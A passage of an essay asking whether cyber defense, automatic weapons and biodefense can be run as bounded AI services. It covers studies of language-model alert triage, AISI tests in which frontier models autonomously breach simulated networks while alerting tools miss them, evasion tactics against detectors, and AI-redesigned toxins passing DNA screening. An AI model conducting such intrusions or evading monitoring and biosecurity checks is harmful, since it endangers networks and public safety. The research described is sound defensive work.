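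Triage is harder in real centers. *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Prinos and Brush, 2026) cites a four-year study in which analysts faced 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, only 0.01 percent of them associated with true attacks. At 24,000 alerts a day, the same triage stage would leave about two true alerts and 480 false ones. A second stage of equal quality would cut the false alerts to about ten if its errors were independent of the first stage's.

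An intruder can make sure that the losses aren't independent. In the example, detection and triage together lose about 6 percent of hostile events. If chance decided each loss separately, the probability of losing all 20 would be less than one in 10^24. But the intruder chooses what he does. If he steals an administrator's password and works through the hospital's own backup program, all 20 events may look like routine maintenance, and the tools will miss them all for the same reason. He can buy the same commercial security product and practice at home until his attack raises no alarm. If he alters the log, every later stage works from false records. He can also set off hundreds of alarms on purpose and carry out the real attack while the analysts are busy with them.

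### Language models as analysts

Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, measured how well a language model triages security alerts. They replayed four days of recorded activity from a network under attack and selected 1,247 of the resulting alerts, including 225 from the attack. The model could search the surrounding records before closing each alert or passing it to an analyst. The researchers compared five common ways of organizing this work. In one, the model answered after a few searches; in others, it took a majority vote of three investigations or reviewed its own decision. Every design missed at least 40.4 percent of the attack alerts.

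The model often treated an empty search as evidence that nothing was wrong. One design closed 98.6 percent of attack alerts when its searches found no records, compared with 30.3 percent when at least one search found something. Self-review made the decisions worse. In one design, it corrected 16 decisions and changed 79 from right to wrong, mostly without looking at new evidence.

The five designs' errors also overlapped even though nobody was trying to make them overlap. On average, the designs missed 53.5 percent of the 225 attack alerts. If their errors had been independent, we would expect all five to miss the same alert at most about 10 times (0.535^5 × 225), but this happened 26 times. All five used GPT-4.1 and the same search tools, so a hospital that bought five such products would not get five independent opinions.

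Tsegai and colleagues then divided the job among four roles, and the same model missed only 3.1 percent. A strategist decides what evidence to look for and proposes a verdict, while an executor runs the searches. An adversary, which can't see the strategist's reasoning, looks for contradictions and missing evidence. A judge then decides or orders another round, and requires more evidence to close an alert than to pass it on. All four work from a ledger that they can add to but not edit. A much smaller model, Qwen3.5 9B, did almost as well with these roles, so the division of work seems to have mattered more than the model. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, a 2026 proposal, also divides the work among several coordinated language models. Hakim, Adil and colleagues reviewed 103 publications from 2019 to early 2026 in *Neuro-Symbolic AI for Cybersecurity* and also found that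 multi-agent and structured designs substantially outperform single agents in complex scenarios.

This is encouraging for a chain of bounded services, but the test was easier than it looks. Two detection rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts, and no harmless activity in the sample triggered either rule. Passing on every alert from those two rules would have caught 97.8 percent of the attack alerts with no false alarms, slightly better than the four roles did. Nobody could have known this beforehand, and on a busier network harmless visitors would trigger the same rules. Still, nearly all the attack alerts came from noisy website scanning, which is very different from a patient intruder with a stolen password. The four roles also passed on about 1.2 percent of harmless alerts, which at 24,000 alerts a day would mean roughly 280 false alarms for every two or three true ones.

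Analysts in one working security operations center used AI more modestly. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, describes a ten-month study in which 45 analysts sent 3,090 queries to GPT-4, or about seven per analyst per month. The most common request, at 31 percent, was for help understanding a command. Such help is a clear example of a bounded service, but GPT-4 is an old model, so the study is weak evidence of what analysts would delegate to a current one.

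### Programs that respond

Many security operations centers already let software respond to alerts without human approval. They use playbooks, prepared lists of steps that start when a particular alert appears. A playbook can isolate a computer from the network, or erase it and reinstall its software.

Newer products can respond to attacks fully automatically, as Microsoft Defender does by default. Prinos and Brush, who work for the security company Horizon3.ai, ran its automated attacker against eight machines protected by Defender. In early trials, Defender blocked user accounts, isolated machines and stopped the attacker's programs, so several attacks in a row produced almost no data. The researchers had to clear the alerts from earlier runs before they could continue, because Defender treated machines with many alerts as high-risk. An automatic response can therefore stop an automated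 attacker, at least on machines already considered high-risk. But customers can't see how Defender decides to block a particular account, and they have only coarse settings to control it.

Researchers have also tried to train defenders by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. They compare the results in the CAGE challenges, a series of contests on simulated networks. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) describes the CAGE 2 network as 13 computers in three sections, which a scripted attacker has to work through to reach an operational target. In CAGE 4, several defenders each guard one section of a larger network whose layout changes from game to game. *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025) explains that the defenders share one score but see only part of the network and can communicate very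 little. This arrangement resembles the division of labor in a real security center.

The best learned defender in CAGE 4 came fifth, according to *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025), so the four entries ahead of it relied on simple heuristics.

In *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) examined the two learned defenders that researchers most often use for comparison, KEEP and H-MARL Expert. They reproduced both published scores, but each had an uncertainty range about 20 points wide, more than four times the gap between first and second place in the contest. About 41 percent of KEEP's losses came from a penalty for restoring machines, and the contest's published reward tables don't list this penalty. By KEEP's own criterion, fewer than half of its restorations were correct.

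The defenders' performance also depended heavily on which attacker they had trained against. Rice and colleagues wrote a second scripted attacker that took control of machines faster and kept returning to those it already held. Against it, both defenders lost about six times as many points. An intelligent intruder would look for this kind of weakness. Rice and colleagues know of no defender in real use that learned its responses by reinforcement learning.

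### AI attackers and empty control rooms

A single AI model can run many intrusions at once. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests this ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practicing attacks. One of its ranges, The Last Ones, imitates a company network. The attack takes 32 steps and ends with the theft of data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups these steps into nine milestones. AISI estimates that people would need 20 hours to complete the attack.

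In April 2026, AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps. The range had no active defenders or defensive software, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI later built a harder range called Zero Energy. The table combines AISI's April results with those from its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* and *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

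| Range | Defenses | Model | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | None active | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | None active | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | None active | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | Hardened network with automated protection on its computers | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | The same | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
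| Zero Energy | The same | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The designers of Zero Energy did not build in a route for the attacker to find. The two Astra models had to obtain an administrator's scrambled password, which they did by running experiments and inventing techniques. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The fastest took just over five hours, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

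Zero Energy still had no security operations center, and neither people nor AI responded to the intrusions. A configuration mistake also gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur quotes the institute's warning that a real attacker would have to "avoid or outpace" any team that was watching. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre says the results provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable team. The results also provide no evidence that a capable team would catch the model.

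*Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* gives limited evidence on whether defenders would notice an attack by AI agents. AISI let agents attack a test copy of its own research platform, and one model found a five-step route to other users' data for less than £150. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agents' activity. A more advanced one flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to take over credentials. The quality of the detection stage therefore made a large difference, and tools later in the chain cannot make up for a missed alert.

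### Months-long attacks and shared case files

An intruder may enter a network in January, steal a password in March and copy a database in June. Prinos and Brush cite research showing that commercial products tend to report each step of such an attack as a separate alert and fail to connect them. Connecting the steps seems to require one agent that watches for months and remembers everything.

With shared case files, events months apart can be connected without an agent that remembers them. Whoever investigates a theft in March records the account, the machine and the time. Whoever investigates a new incident in June searches the files, finds the same account and connects the two events. Neither investigation has to last more than an hour, and people can read the files, which they can't do with an agent's internal memory.

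The case file fails when the early events never enter it. If triage closed the January alert, there may be no case to find, and the center may have deleted the underlying log by June. If the center keeps everything, six months at 1,020 alerts a day produce about 184,000 alerts and 17 billion possible pairs, so somebody has to guess which connections are worth checking. A service can test one guess at a time ("Which accounts used in June first appeared on a suspicious machine?") and then stop. But to produce good guesses, it needs considerable freedom to choose its searches, as well as the broad knowledge that any coordinator needs.

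### Fast attacks and prepared responses

Rice and colleagues note that intruders can move from one machine to the next within minutes. An analyst may need longer than that just to read the alert, so the center can approve certain responses in advance. For example, if an office laptop starts encrypting large numbers of files, a program might isolate it for up to an hour and call an analyst. The program has standing authority for only one action on one kind of machine.

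Isolating a machine is worthwhile when

p × H > (1 − p) × C,

where p is the chance that the alert is real, H is the harm that isolation would prevent on a compromised machine, and C is the cost of isolating a healthy one. In Axelsson's setting, with 19 true and 20 false alerts after triage, H needs to be only slightly larger than C. With the two true and 480 false alerts of a real center, H would have to be more than 200 times C. That may be reasonable for an office laptop, but hardly for a computer that monitors patients in intensive care. The center therefore has to approve responses separately for different machines, and demand much stronger evidence for some of them.

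Attackers can also use a prepared response against its owner. If a program isolates every machine that shows signs of infection, an intruder can fake those signs on the pharmacy's computers, and the program will shut the pharmacy down. The center could require approval after five isolations in an hour, but then the intruder can use up those five on decoys before starting the real attack.

Being able to undo these mistakes limits the damage, but doesn't prevent all of it. Prinos and Brush could release isolated machines with a program, but had to unblock each user account by hand in Microsoft's control panel. A doctor locked out for an hour still loses that time, and isolating a machine doesn't recover data that has already left the network. Security software can also disable a great many machines by mistake, as it did in the CrowdStrike outage of 2024.

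### Opponents that adapt

AI-assisted attackers have recently targeted the Canadian government, the European Commission and a UK government department, according to The Jakarta Post. A defender can handle a large number of attacks by running more copies of each service. The speed of attacks is not yet decisive either. A defender who reviewed the network hourly would have had about 15 chances to notice GPT-6.2 Astra's median attack on Zero Energy, and five chances to notice its fastest.

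New techniques are harder to counter because a playbook covers only what its author expected. Defenders can still monitor things that most intruders need, such as administrators' passwords. They can also set traps, such as a decoy account that no employee has any reason to use. Such an account produces almost no harmless events, so nearly every alert from it is real and the base-rate problem largely disappears. However, an intruder who recognizes the decoy will avoid it.

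Prepared responses are weakest once the intruder knows he has been found. Suppose the center isolates one machine and he moves to another, where he starts deleting backups. The center's next move depends on his reaction, and no list of responses can cover every sequence. In an ordinary hospital, human responders can take over, unlike on the cut-off military vehicle for which Kott wanted a defense agent. If the intruder is too fast for them, they could start an agent for that one incident, with four hours' authority to isolate 50 named machines but not to erase anything. While it ran, the agent would be highly goal-directed and would have to predict an opponent. It would still be a bounded service, because its authority would end after four hours whether or not it had stopped the intruder. CAGE's attackers follow scripts and nobody responds to the attacks on AISI's ranges, so neither gives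 much evidence of how such an agent would perform against an intruder who adapts.

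## Can automatic force be confined to a narrow envelope?

An agent with four hours' authority over 50 named machines would depend on limits that people set before the fight begins. Navies have relied on similar limits since about 1980 for automatic guns that shoot down missiles without waiting for permission, but only within a set envelope. This is the most dangerous form of standing authority, so the guns are a good test of whether people can grant it safely without granting much else.

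### From detection to firing

The Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that the US Navy and many other navies mount on ships as the last defense against missiles. When its search radar finds an object, a computer works out the object's speed and course. The computer discards objects that are moving away, are too slow or too fast, or couldn't turn sharply enough to hit the ship. If anything is left, a second radar tracks it and the gun swings toward it. Once the object is in range, the gun fires up to 75 rounds a second. The radar follows both the target and the bullets, and the computer shifts the aim to close the gap between them. When the target is gone, the gun stops and the search resumes.

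The computer only has to predict where the missile will be in the next second or two, which doesn't require a model of the enemy's plans.

Suppose a missile flies 4 meters above the sea at 300 meters per second, a little below the speed of sound, and the ship's radar stands 15 meters above the water. The curve of the Earth hides the missile until it is about 24 kilometers away (4.12 × (√15 + √4)), which leaves 80 seconds before impact. The Phalanx gun is effective only within about 1.5 kilometers, which the missile covers in five seconds. A missile flying at 850 meters per second leaves 28 seconds from the horizon and less than two in the gun's range. A sailor might be able to approve one burst in five seconds, but couldn't correct the aim as the gun fired.

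Other defenses have more time or less, depending mostly on how large an area they protect.

| System | What it protects | Time to act | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trophy | One tank | Under half a second against a grenade fired from 100 meters | Switch it on |
| Phalanx | One ship | Two to five seconds in range | Switch it on; can stop it |
| Iron Dome | A town | About 15 seconds against the shortest-range rockets | Supervise the launches |
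| Patriot | A base or city | Often a minute or more | Approve each launch, or select an automatic mode |
| Aegis | A group of ships | From seconds to several minutes | Approve each launch, or set rules for automatic fire |

A person needs about a fifth of a second just to press a button when a light comes on, so nobody could approve Trophy's shots in time. Iron Dome's computer predicts where each rocket will land, and the battery ignores those heading for open ground, which usefully narrows its envelope.

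The Phalanx's envelope has five parts. The gun may engage only objects that are in the air, move in a certain way, and threaten the ship. The crew chooses when it may fire automatically, and an operator can stop it. If the operator takes one second to notice a mistake and react, the gun will already have fired 75 rounds, so the ability to stop it protects mainly against repeated mistakes.

### What the American directive allows

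The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, sets out US policy on such weapons. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A Phalanx in automatic mode fits this definition. The directive permits such weapons, but three senior officials must approve most of them before formal development and again before the military fields them.

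A weapon used for local defense is exempt from this review if it meets three conditions. An operator must supervise it and be able to end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. It must target equipment, not people. It must be defending an installation with personnel, or a vehicle or ship with people on board, against a "time-critical" attack or a "saturation" attack, meaning one with too many weapons at once for the defense to handle normally. Commanders need specific approval to use an exempt weapon outside these conditions.

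Whether exempt or not, a weapon must finish its engagement within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get more input from the operator. The Department of Defense also requires realistic tests against adversaries who adapt. A weapon that has passed the senior review needs a new one if its algorithms, targets or the expected countermeasures change substantially. An enemy may well design a missile that weaves or dives to escape the gun's tests, but engineers can respond by revising the software and testing it again, so the gun doesn't have to learn during the battle.

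The exemption was widened in 2023. Breaking Defense reported that the new version added systems that defend unmanned vehicles, and the analyst Zachary Kallenborn said this made it easier to develop an armed robot dog. The added clause also doesn't repeat the condition that the attack be time-critical or a saturation attack. Automatic fire can therefore be exempt from senior review even when nobody is aboard and time isn't short. That is hard to justify by the need to react quickly, which is the justification for the Phalanx.

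A further revision is overdue. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the directive updated within 90 days and reviewed every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* dates the order to June 5, so the update was due by September 3. In late July, Tan (2026) was still arguing for new definitions in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised directive by early December 2026, so the 2023 text remains the latest known version.

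Officials can also waive the senior review when the military need is urgent. Congress has not limited the number of waivers, but it requires the Pentagon to notify congressional defense committees within 30 days and give the reason and expected duration, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws.

### When the envelope failed

Seven well-known failures of air and missile defense had quite different causes.

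| Year | What happened | Deaths | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | Iraqi missiles hit the frigate USS Stark | 37 | Settings and operators |
| 1988 | The Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 | 290 | Operators |
| 1991 | A Patriot battery failed to engage a Scud missile at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia | 28 | Machine |
| 2003 | A Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado | 2 | Settings and operators |
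| 2003 | A Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 | 1 | Machine and settings |
| 2020 | An Iranian missile crew shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 | 176 | Settings and operators |
| 2024 | The Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 | 0 | Operators |

The Dhahran failure came from a rounding error. The Patriot's computer counted time in tenths of a second, which binary can't represent exactly, so each tick added an error of about 0.000000095 seconds. After the battery had run for about 100 hours, or 3.6 million ticks, its clock was off by 0.34 seconds. A Scud travels nearly 600 meters in that time, so the radar searched the wrong part of the sky. The developers had expected crews to run the system for much shorter periods. Restarting it would have reset the error, so an enforced limit on running time could have prevented this failure.

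The Tornado was shot down partly because Patriot's envelope was too broad. Patriot's computer had rules for recognizing missiles that home in on the system's radar. Britain's board of inquiry found that these rules were very general because they had to cover many such missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq might have. The Tornado fitted the rules as it descended toward its base. Its identification transponder was probably not working, and the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. They approved the launch, as operators who defer to machines often do.

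In the F/A-18's case, the Patriot system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original directive in 2012, recounts in his book *Army of None* that an officer then ordered the launchers to be made ready. The officer did not intend to fire, but the battery was in automatic mode, so readying the launchers let it fire. The machine's error became fatal because the officer misunderstood the setting.

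The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, noted in 2005 that friendly aircraft had made about 41,000 flights in the war, while the Patriots had only nine ballistic missiles to engage. Two wrongful shootdowns in 41,000 flights is an error rate of about one in 20,000. Not every flight passed near a Patriot, so the rate for those that did was higher, but probably still low. Because missiles were so rare, even a low error rate meant that two of the 11 real objects in this count were friendly, which is the same problem Axelsson described for network alerts.

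Requiring a human decision at each launch does not ensure that force stays within a narrow envelope. The USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when it shot down Iran Air 655, an Airbus climbing out of Bandar Abbas on a scheduled flight. The ship's Aegis system correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing and sending a civilian code. But the crew told the captain it was descending toward them, and one operator had linked it to a military code that probably came from another aircraft, which was on the ground. The captain authorized two missiles. The Navy's investigators blamed stress and the crew's tendency to fit the data to the attack they expected. The equipment also contributed, because its main displays did not show altitude and operators had to compare successive numbers to see whether an aircraft was climbing.

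A rule allowing automatic fire only at diving aircraft would have spared the airliner. But the crew thought they were facing a fighter, and fighters can attack from many heights and directions. A rule broad enough to cover all those attacks would also have covered airliners. No narrow envelope fit that threat, so the Navy left the decision to people, who wrongly chose to fire.

Flight 752 was shot down because of both an equipment error and a bad decision. According to Iran's investigators, a missile crew near Tehran had moved its launcher and failed to realign the radar, so its bearings were off by more than 100 degrees. The airliner seemed to be approaching from a direction where the crew expected no civilian traffic. The operator could not reach his commanders and fired without permission. In February 2024, the German frigate Hessen fired two missiles at an American drone, which survived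 only because both missiles malfunctioned. In December 2024, the Gettysburg's crew mistook a returning American jet for an enemy missile over the Red Sea and shot it down. Both aviators ejected and survived.

Too much caution can be just as deadly. An envelope narrow enough to rule out every possible mistake would also keep the system from responding to many attacks. When two Iraqi missiles hit the USS Stark in 1987, the ship's Phalanx gun was on standby and did not fire.

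The Phalanx itself has killed few people by accident. Two died in exercises, one in 1983 from debris and one in 1989 when a gun kept firing at a falling target and hit another ship. In 1991, a Phalanx on the frigate USS Jarrett fired at a cloud of decoy metal strips and hit the battleship USS Missouri, without hurting anyone. The gun rarely fires in combat, so this record is limited. But it should be safer than Patriot or Aegis because it engages targets within a couple of kilometers of its own ship, where few harmless aircraft fly fast toward it, while the larger systems cover airspace that airliners and friendly jets also use.

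### A network has no geometry

The Phalanx's envelope works because the speed that makes a missile dangerous also identifies it as a target. A missile could avoid a gun that engages only fast targets by flying at 50 meters per second, but it would then spend 30 seconds in the gun's range instead of five, giving other weapons much longer to hit it.

Malicious software has no comparable feature. It does not have to cross a distance where the defender can see it coming, and it may start from a trusted employee's computer. Disguising a program is usually easy for an attacker, and the disguised program is often just as harmful. Directive 3000.09 does not apply here because it excludes cyberspace capabilities.

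Defenders can still build substitutes for the geometry that networks lack. The weapon cases suggest five conditions for a sound envelope, and a network can partly meet each one.

| Condition | Against a missile | Closest substitute on a network | How an attacker might get around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attack has a feature it can't do without | High speed toward the ship | Large transfers of data | Steal the data slowly |
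| Harmless things rarely have that feature | Few friendly aircraft approach this way | Decoy accounts that no employee uses | Recognize and avoid the decoys |
| Force applies only in a known area | Targets close to the ship | A list of machines the program may isolate | Move to a machine that isn't on the list |
| A mistake does limited harm | Short bursts over open sea | Isolation that ends after an hour | Provoke the same mistake many times |
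| People choose when it operates and can stop it | Automatic fire only when the crew enables it | Authority that expires | Wait until it expires |

A rate limit is the kind of limit most like a physical one, because staying under it slows the attacker down. Suppose a hospital has a million patient records, a clerk rarely opens more than 100 a day, and the software blocks any account that reaches 200 in a day. A thief with one stolen account would need 5,000 days to copy everything. With 100 accounts, it would take only 50 days, but the thief would first have to steal 100 passwords and could be noticed each time. Circuit breakers, which cut off a whole service when its activity passes a limit, use the same idea. Rate limits don't stop an attack that needs only one command, such as shutting down a pump.

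Defenders can also make harmless activity easier to recognize. The controllers in a water plant may exchange only a few dozen kinds of message, so an automatic rule can block all others with few false alarms. Gateways between parts of a network limit the places where an attacker can enter, and an isolating kernel like seL4 makes the boundary much harder to cross. These measures work best on systems that do few things. In an office network, where people install programs and send each other files all day, harmless activity is harder to tell from an attack.

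The machines also judge different things. The Phalanx applies numerical tests to speed and direction. A language model that decides whether an email exchange looks like preparation for a theft has to interpret the text, part of which the intruder may have written. The owners can set firm limits on which accounts the model may block, but they can't define its targets as exactly as a gun's designers can. Such an envelope therefore does much more to limit the damage from a wrong judgment than to prevent one.

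### Pressure to widen the envelope

Drones are eroding the speed difference that kept the old envelopes narrow. Suppose a gun ignores everything slower than 100 meters per second. It won't fire on helicopters or light aircraft, but many of the long-range attack drones that Russia sends against Ukraine cruise at around 50 meters per second, so it will ignore them too. If the crew lowers the limit to 40, the gun can engage those drones, but it can also shoot down a helicopter. The attacker accepts the disadvantage of flying slowly because drones are cheap enough to send in large numbers.

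A large attack can also leave a human operator too little time to approve every shot. If radar detects 60 drones 3 kilometers away, flying at 30 meters per second, the defenders have 100 seconds to respond. An operator who needs five seconds per drone can approve only 20 shots before the rest arrive.

One option is to approve all 60 drones at once. Under Directive 3000.09, a weapon counts as semi-autonomous rather than autonomous if it engages only a specific group that an operator has selected, such as a particular flight of aircraft. A general class, such as every drone of a certain model, does not qualify. One decision could therefore cover the whole swarm without allowing the gun to fire at later arrivals. A single approval becomes difficult if the drones arrive from several directions or mix with friendly ones. The defenders could also close the airspace to all other traffic for an hour,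 which would make a wide envelope safer by keeping harmless aircraft out of it.

In late September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo meant to speed up the use of counter-drone systems, which include sensors as well as weapons. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that commanders are to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system, and that approvers are to issue interim or time-limited approvals when tests suggest a low or manageable risk. It is reasonable to count delay as a risk, as the Stark case shows. The department says the memo does not change the rules for operational use. But interim approvals let crews use systems before the longer-term paperwork is complete, and the Patriot cases show that a lot can depend on a setting nobody has examined closely.

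Other plans go beyond defense against drones. The military aims to have a new Autonomous Warfare Command in initial operation by October 2027, according to Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). Targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 but did not publish describes future AI that initiates actions while people monitor them. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* quotes a line from the doctrine that the speed of war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems." A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The two statements can both be true, because the doctrine is about a possible future. The technology may also be further off than the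 plans suggest. Defense Daily's *Former Ukrainian Adviser Says Drones Still Lack Full Autonomy* reports that Kateryna Bondar, the former adviser, said in late November that drones able to operate with little or no human intervention still fell short of their promise.

Wider envelopes need closer monitoring, because conditions can change after the tests. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials from ten military AI projects. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. The sample was small, since there are more than 300 projects, and some were at an early stage.

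An envelope can also widen without any single weapon gaining authority. Software increasingly finds targets, ranks them and matches them with weapons. CSIS argues for treating this whole kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. Directive 3000.09 covers only weapon systems, so this would need a new definition. Without one, each program in the chain could stay within its own limits while the operator at the end had a few seconds to approve a target that software had found, identified and ranked.

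## Can biodefense be divided into bounded services?

An epidemic takes weeks or months to spread, so health officials often have days to make a decision, while a ship's crew has seconds. Biodefense work is also divided among separate organizations. Companies that make DNA check their customers' orders, laboratories look for viruses in sewage, and drug companies design vaccines. Each of these functions can have its own input, output and authority.

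| Function | Input | Output | Authority | What people decide next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening DNA orders | An order and the customer's identity | Clearance or a flag | May hold an order | Whether to make the DNA or report the customer |
| Sequencing wastewater and travelers' samples | Sewage or nasal swabs | An alert about a suspicious sequence | May order more sequencing | Whether to warn hospitals and the public |
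| Forecasting outbreaks | Case counts and travel data | Probabilities of future case numbers | None | Whether to close schools or move supplies |
| Designing vaccines and drugs | A pathogen's genome | A ranked list of candidates | None | Which candidates to test in people |
| Cleaning indoor air | The air in a room | Air with fewer germs | May run fans, filters and lamps | Where to install them |

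Nothing in the table requires a program that pursues a goal for months. A forecasting program, for example, can run once a week and stop. The air filter runs all year, but it has no more of a goal than a virus scanner.

### Checking orders for DNA

Biologists often order DNA online. They send a company a sequence of nucleotides, the chemical letters of DNA, and receive the molecules by mail. An AI system can design a dangerous protein, but somebody still has to make it, so the DNA order is a good place to stop the protein from being made.

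*It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, by Gammack, who works for a DNA synthesis company, describes how these companies screen orders. Software compares each order with known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, the company investigates the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. The software therefore needs very little authority, since a wrong flag usually only delays a legitimate scientist. Wrong flags are common, though. *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening*, a 2026 review, cites a test of BLAST, the most widely used program for comparing sequences, in which an average of 34 percent of the results wrongly indicated a similarity to a pathogen or toxin.

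Missed threats are more serious. A protein can often keep its shape after many of its building blocks have changed, and AI design tools can propose such changes. According to The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and the biochemist David Baker used this approach to redesign the toxin ricin in 2023. They sent the redesigned sequences to four DNA companies, whose screening passed almost all of them.

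*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, a larger study led by Microsoft researchers, appeared in *Science* in 2025. The researchers generated more than 75,000 variants of hazardous proteins and ran them through the companies' screening software, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*. Thousands got through, and the software's makers then wrote patches. The patched tools flagged an average of 97 percent of the variants that the researchers judged most likely to work, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues report in *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*. The improvement is large, but the result is not directly comparable with that of the 2023 trial, which used a single toxin, because the 97 percent covers only the likeliest variants of many proteins.

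The researchers worked entirely on computers and made none of the proteins, so the remaining 3 percent does not mean that 3 percent of attackers would succeed. *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies* later tested the approach in the laboratory with harmless proteins. Its results suggest that the design tools may not yet be able to produce a working protein that looks different enough to escape the patched software.

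Repeated attempts matter more. If each attempt had an independent 3 percent chance of passing, a customer who kept trying would set off about 32 flags on average before an order got through. The customer can keep trying if the company only refuses the flagged orders, but reporting them gives investigators many chances to catch him.

The screening software adapted in the way Drexler described for services: people found the weakness, rewrote the software and distributed a new version.

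A customer might also order a gene in pieces. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) cut 5,505 redesigned sequences into about 700,000 fragments and tested the four patched tools on them. Two tools reliably detected fragments as short as 50 nucleotides without further changes. A third missed too many dangerous sequences and the fourth flagged too many harmless ones, but newer versions of both did better.

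All four tools still rely on resemblance to known sequences. They will fail if AI learns to design working proteins that barely resemble anything in nature, although Wittmann and colleagues think current design models are largely incapable of this. The purpose of a fragment is harder to infer the shorter it is, and software that predicts a sequence's function is not ready for use. Wittmann and colleagues expect that screeners will probably also need to consider the customer and the customer's other orders. This would make the task broader, because someone would have to combine information that no single order contains.

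### Screening rules in 2026

Until recently, a company in the United States could skip nucleic acid screening. The government published voluntary guidance in 2010. An executive order in 2023 made screening a condition of federal research funding, and another in 2025 withdrew that requirement, as *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) recounts.

On November 5, 2026, the White House issued a stricter policy. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by two biosecurity specialists at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, explains how it will work when it takes full effect in October 2027. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. The suppliers must check their customers and screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more with software that the National Institute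 of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. The screeners must report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI. A researcher can lose up to five years of federal funding for a violation.

The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. A new machine must block any job that a verified screener has not authorized, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified. This restriction is an envelope like a ship gun's, and the machine enforces it without judging the customer's intentions.

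The policy has large gaps. Privately funded laboratories can still buy synthetic DNA from anyone. In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, 王 (2026) cites Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins, who points out that the policy leaves out the many benchtop machines already in use, and that people can modify DNA without synthesizing it from scratch. The article also cites Drew Endy of Stanford, who doubts that NIST will have the money for so much work in so little time but considers the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress.

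A bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026 would extend the duty to every supplier, and a similar bill is before the House. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter in June asking for mandatory screening. Neither bill had passed by mid-November, when NTI urged the next Congress to combine them.

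American law would still leave the problem of suppliers in other countries. The UK, the European Union and New Zealand have put forward their own screening frameworks. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* estimates that China has about 34 percent of the world's DNA synthesis providers and proposes putting screening on the agenda of the US–China talks on AI. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, is more hopeful about economic pressure, suggesting that many foreign companies may adopt screening without a treaty if they have to screen to sell to Americans.

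### Looking for an unknown virus

Screening can't stop a natural virus or an attacker who gets a pathogen some other way, so defenders also need to notice an outbreak early. An ordinary PCR test detects only the virus it was designed to find. Metagenomic sequencing reads fragments of all the genetic material in a sample (each fragment is called a "read"), so it can detect a virus nobody has seen before.

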